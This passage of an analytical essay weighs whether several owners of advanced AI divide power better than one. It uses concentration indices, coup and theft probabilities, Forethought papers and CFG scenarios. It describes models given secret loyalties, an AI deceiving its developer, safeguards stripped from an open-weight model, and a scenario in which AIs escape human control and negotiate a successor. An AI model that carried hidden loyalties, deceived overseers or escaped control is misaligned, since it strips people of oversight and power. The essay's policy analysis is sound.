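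Gan finds that some domestic rules, such as a monthly limit on risk, make the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raise the overall chance of one if the follower keeps racing. These rules slow the leader most when its AI is already very capable, which lets a follower with less productive safety research catch up at the most dangerous stage.

Anthropic has said that it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its security in January. By these estimates, it could do so for several months without losing its lead over Chinese developers. It has much less time before OpenAI catches up, unless OpenAI waits too.

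## Is power less concentrated with several owners than with one?

Several owners of advanced AI can restrain each other and still have enormous power over people who own none. Owners A and B might be so evenly matched that neither dares to attack the other, while both sell country C's government the tools to spy on its citizens. Those citizens would be no freer than if A had no rival. Conversely, a law might force a single owner to serve everybody on equal terms, which would give everyone else a fairly good deal.

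### Measuring concentration among owners

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of suppliers' market shares, can also show how unevenly owners divide advanced AI among themselves. With shares written as fractions, a single owner scores 1 and a crowd of tiny owners scores close to 0. Three owners with 80, 15 and 5 per cent score

0.80² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.665

Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal owners that would produce the same score.

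| Owners' shares | Index | Equivalent number of equal owners |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 0.665 | 1.5 |
| Three equal shares | 0.333 | 3 |
| 95%, 5% (the leader takes over the second owner) | 0.905 | 1.1 |
| 80%, 20% (the two followers merge) | 0.680 | 1.5 |

The leader's share accounts for 96 per cent of the index's value of 0.665, so small owners barely affect it. Splitting the last 5 per cent among 50 companies would lower the index only to 0.663.

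The shares have to be shares of something that adds up, such as compute, which rules out scores on capability tests.

The index also depends on who counts as one owner. Five American companies owned about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Google alone owned about a quarter. If the other four owned equal amounts, the five companies would contribute about 0.11 to the index as separate owners and 0.49 as a single national project. The American government could cause most of that increase by taking control of the companies, without anyone building or moving a chip.

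### What the index leaves out

The index treats power as if it grew smoothly with size, but some contests have a threshold. Suppose that any owner or coalition with more than half of the world's compute decides the outcome. If the shares are 80, 15 and 5 per cent, the largest owner decides everything and the other two have no influence. If the shares are 48, 47 and 5 per cent, any two owners can form a majority, so the smallest has as much bargaining power as the largest. The index falls only from 0.665 to 0.454, even though the largest owner can no longer decide anything alone.

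It can even move the wrong way. When the two followers merge, the index rises slightly, although the leader now faces a stronger rival.

The concentration score does not reflect collusion or dependence on a common supplier. Three equal owners score 0.333 even if they agree on their prices and conditions, in which case their customers face in effect one seller. If all three need chips from the same company, that company can decide which of them grows, and its government may be able to make that decision for it.

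A worldwide index can also hide local monopolies. If three equal owners each control a third of the world and keep the others out, the index is 0.333 worldwide but 1 within each third.

The index does not reflect how many people own nothing. If each owner is a group of 1,000 people in a world of eight billion, going from one owner to three equal ones cuts the index by two-thirds but reduces the number of people without any ownership by only 2,000. The index also stays the same if AI goes from doing 1 per cent of the world's work to doing half of it, though the owners would then have far more power over everyone else.

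### One Western project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers both kinds of power in asking whether the United States and its allies should merge their efforts to build AGI into one project. China would presumably continue its own efforts, so a merger would reduce the number of owners worldwide but still leave at least two. The paper tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

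It expects this to happen in several ways. The merged project would have more resources than any of its predecessors, and no Western rival with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct. Outsiders would probably get worse access to advanced AI, because competition pushes companies to sell better products sooner and more cheaply. The project would also be closer to the American government, because the president has limited time and one project could get much more of it than each of five could. The government and the project would then be less able to check each other.

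A single project could have safeguards against concentrating power. It might do only pre-training and safety testing, and share models nearly as good as its best with many private companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers. The law could forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in media companies. Customers would then have many sellers to choose from, even though one body owned the underlying technology. Forethought worries that these safeguards would depend on policy, which a very powerful project might ignore. A company with competitors, by contrast, has to sell good products to survive.

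The contrast between one owner and several depends on the competitors having similarly capable systems. If owner A is far ahead of owner B, A can keep its best system to itself, sell one slightly better than B's, and still have most customers. In that case, competition doesn't force A to share much more than its rivals already offer.

Forethought suggests rules to stop a leader from pulling away. One would require the leader to sell other projects the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. If compute and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year, effective compute grows ninefold, so a buyer would be about a year behind. That is longer than China's present lag, so the rule would make little difference today. But in an intelligence explosion, the leader's effective compute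 might grow tenfold in weeks, and the rule would then prevent an enormous capability gap.

A merger would also affect safety. It would end racing between Western companies, and their pooled compute might give the United States a long enough lead to pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by pooling its own compute or blockading Taiwan. A single project would also be harder to steal from, but a more valuable target. Forethought can't tell how these effects balance out, and thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

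Governments could also own one AI project jointly, an idea that Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores. The AI would have one owner on the index, but no single government would necessarily control it. How much this arrangement divided power would depend on the voting rules and on whether the country hosting the data centres could seize them.

### Rivals as watchdogs

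If A secretly programs its AI to favour its own interests, other AI developers are the most likely to notice, because they know what to look for and would benefit from exposing it. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* applies similar reasoning to an AI that deceives its own developer. Many independent organisations will usually test a system more thoroughly than one will, and a large public often finds flaws that a company's own testers missed.

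Suppose four rivals each have an independent 40 per cent chance of spotting an abuse. The chance that at least one of them spots it is 87 per cent. If A is superhuman and hides its abuses so well that each rival's chance drops to 5 per cent, the combined chance falls to 19 per cent. It would take 40 such rivals to get back to 87 per cent.

Some abuses would still be visible. B doesn't need to understand A's model to discover that A has bought a television network or charges some political parties more than others. A's employees could also report what they have seen, and this would be less risky for them because they could go to other employers. But a human-level rival might well miss a flaw inside the model itself, and it could not examine a model that A used only in-house.

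### Whether users can leave

One of CFG's scenarios, "Big AI", has two endings, and which one occurs depends largely on whether customers have alternatives. In both, five American companies dominate the market, and the United States restricts open-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

In "The agent economy", the restriction covers the release of such models, and the European company NimbusAI trains its own, which rivals the American ones on most popular tasks. When American companies lobby against European regulation, the European Union is able to resist. One company withdraws and the other four stay. Dissatisfied users can switch to open agents, which are slightly worse.

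In "Silicon blackmail", the American order goes further and bars cloud companies from hosting the training of large open-weight models, even abroad. Two of the five companies have already left Europe, and the other three hint that they may follow. Brussels refuses to give in, the companies start to suspend their services, and Europe scrambles to keep essential systems running.

These stories are invented and can't show which outcome is likelier. The number of American owners is the same in both endings, so it can't explain why Europe is safer in the first. Europe is safer there because it has a substitute that is good enough for most purposes. This matches the pricing example, where C's minimum gain depends on how good B's system is, regardless of what A's can do.

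If A's system were superhuman, a human-level substitute would still protect a tax office or a school, but not a company whose competitors all stayed with A. Some owners are also harder to leave than others. A shop can cancel a subscription, but someone whose government uses AI to police the streets would have to emigrate.

### Who could seize the state?

A coup normally needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to turn up for work, and enough of them can stop a coup by refusing. If AI ran the weapons and the government offices, a small group that controlled the AI would need hardly anyone else's cooperation.

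Forethought thinks a single project would make such a coup easier. The project could keep exclusive use of the most advanced systems, because it would have no Western rival with similar systems and no competitive pressure to sell its own. It would also find it easier to install a secret loyalty, which makes a model serve one person or group while appearing to serve its official users. Soldiers and ministers might rely on the model for years before it turned against them.

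With several owners, more people are able to attempt a coup, but each attempt meets more resistance. Suppose, for illustration, that each owner has a 2 per cent chance of attempting a coup in a given year. If a single owner's attempts succeed 90 per cent of the time, the yearly risk of a successful coup is 1.8 per cent. Five owners would make five times as many attempts, so they are safer than one only if each attempt has less than about an 18 per cent chance of success. If resistance from the other four cuts that chance to 10 per cent, the yearly risk is about 1 per cent.

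Now suppose the five are unequal, and A is so far ahead that it would still succeed 90 per cent of the time. A alone then poses a risk of 1.8 per cent, the same as a single owner, so its four rivals add no protection.

The plotter might instead be a head of government who needs a supplier of obedient AI. If a single project has a 30 per cent chance of agreeing, then with five independent companies, each with that same chance, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one will agree. If one does, the other four's refusal protects the country only if their AI can help somebody resist. Inequality between the companies could help, because if only A's system is good enough to carry out the coup, A's refusal is enough to prevent it, and A's staff become the people to persuade.

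A state can also avoid depending on any one model. It might buy software for its drones from A and for its communications from B, so that a secret loyalty in one model would not give anyone control of both. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* recommends a similar rule for computer security, the principle of least authority, which gives each part of a system access only to what it needs for its job. It cites seL4, a small operating-system core built this way, which protected autonomous systems from expert hackers in an American military test.

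The drawback of dividing the state's important functions between suppliers A and B is that some of the army's software comes from B. A general may hardly notice if B's software is nearly as good as A's, but if A's is superhuman, the general will want it for everything, especially if an enemy might have something similar. The larger the gap, the more tempted the state will be to give all its important functions to one supplier.

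### Owners who join forces

In "Silicon blackmail", people suspect that the five companies have quietly divided the world market among themselves and are keeping new competitors out. The companies don't need to merge to do this. A merger would at least be public, and competition authorities could try to block it.

Forethought thinks that more than one owner could remain even as costs rise. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make money. This assumes an equal split. Suppose total revenue is $100 billion and each project spends $40 billion on training. With equal shares, each takes $50 billion and makes a profit. If the split is 80 to 20 per cent, the smaller project takes $20 billion and loses $20 billion. It would break even only if total revenue were $200 billion. With a 5 per cent share, it would need total revenue of $800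 billion.

The example overstates followers' disadvantage, since they can often train more cheaply by learning from the leader. It also overstates what equal competitors would earn, because competition between them would lower prices and shrink the total. Even so, a struggling follower has a reason to sell itself to the leader or accept whatever terms the leader offers for leaving it alone.

Better tools for cooperation could help either side. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests that personal AI agents could make it easy for ordinary people to find partners, negotiate and enforce agreements. For example, a million small customers might each agree to leave A if the others did too. The paper also describes agents that can read each other's code to verify in advance that they will keep an agreement. But A and B could use the same technique to enforce a secret cartel, which would be much easier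 to organise because there are only two of them.

CFG's darkest ending, "Loss of control", is an extreme case of cooperation among the powerful. Advanced AIs with conflicting goals have escaped human control. They avoid open war for fear of destroying each other, and after months of negotiation they build a single successor, Descendent, whose goals are a weighted compromise between theirs. The balance of power protects the AIs from each other, but humans have no say in the negotiations. People end up in comfortable enclaves that they may never leave, and they get even that only because a few of the AIs cared about them.

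The AIs in this story are all superintelligent. If the gap in their capabilities had been larger, the strongest might not have compromised. Humans would have been no better off, because they would have gained no power whether the AIs made a deal or one of them won.

### Separate territories

If the owners are states, several can coexist for a long time without giving anyone a choice between them. In CFG's "Multipolar world", a Chinese blockade of Taiwan leads to a nuclear stand-off with the United States and then to an uneasy truce over military AI. The European Union helps monitor the truce, argues that it must understand the technology to inspect it, and gets permission to build its own advanced AI. The world settles into three blocs that watch one another.

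Ordinary people gain little from this balance. Monitors can't reliably tell harmless commercial use of AI from covert training, so governments severely restrict commercial use. People can't use systems that they know could transform the economy.

Forethought expects several projects to widen access, but in this scenario several owners restrict it. This is because companies competing for customers gain by selling their best systems, while states competing for military advantage gain by hiding theirs. AI companies in 2026 are partly in both positions. They sell to the public, but their governments decide who may buy some of the strongest models.

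*Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues from history that rule by a single centre tends to go with totalitarianism and even genocide, and that institutions with several centres of power have served people better. This is a strong argument, but it concerns the division of power inside a country. Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union existed in a world of several great powers, and that did not protect the people living under them. Similarly, if three states owned advanced AI, all three could be dictatorships.

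The gap between the blocs affects how concentrated power is within each one. If the blocs are nearly equal, each government can tell its citizens that it must control all AI to keep up. The government of a bloc far ahead has less of an excuse, and could let its people use AI more freely with less risk of falling behind. Whether it would do so depends on its politics. The other blocs might tighten their control further because they were losing.

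### When dangerous capabilities spread

Dividing up AI can also give power to people who use it to hurt others. In CFG's "Decentralised mayhem", the American company OmniAI releases an open-weight model with safeguards designed to withstand tampering. Within months, researchers remove them without making the model worse. Criminals then overwhelm shops, logistics networks and town halls with ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays.

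More owners also mean more places to steal a model from. If each of five owners has a 10 per cent chance of having its model stolen in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent. But for the most dangerous capabilities, only the owners that have them should be counted. If A alone is superhuman, there is only one superhuman model to steal, and a thief who robs B may get nothing better than a model that anyone can download. However, every capable spy agency will concentrate on stealing A's model.

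CFG's "Take-off" scenario suggests another benefit of unequal access to AI. In it, terrorists use an open-weight model without safeguards to engineer a virus, which they release at an airport. Intelligence agencies with superintelligent systems pick up suspicious signals, and flights stop in time to contain the outbreak, although a few people die. Here, stronger AI held by a few states limits the damage from AI that anyone can use. This works only if those states use their AI to protect others and if detecting an attack is easier than carrying one out.

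Attacks like these tend to concentrate power again. In "Decentralised mayhem", the United States, the European Union and China all ban the open publication of large models, and the European Union gives its cybersecurity agency the emergency powers of an international police force. Small businesses have to buy protection from closed AI companies. The businesses believe some of these companies created the market for protection by releasing unsafe models.

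If only A has superhuman AI, the spread of human-level AI could expose C to the dangers of both widespread AI and concentrated power. A gang could use B's open-weight model to attack C's hospitals, but the model would not make C strong enough to stand up to A. C would then have to ask A for protection, and A could set the terms.
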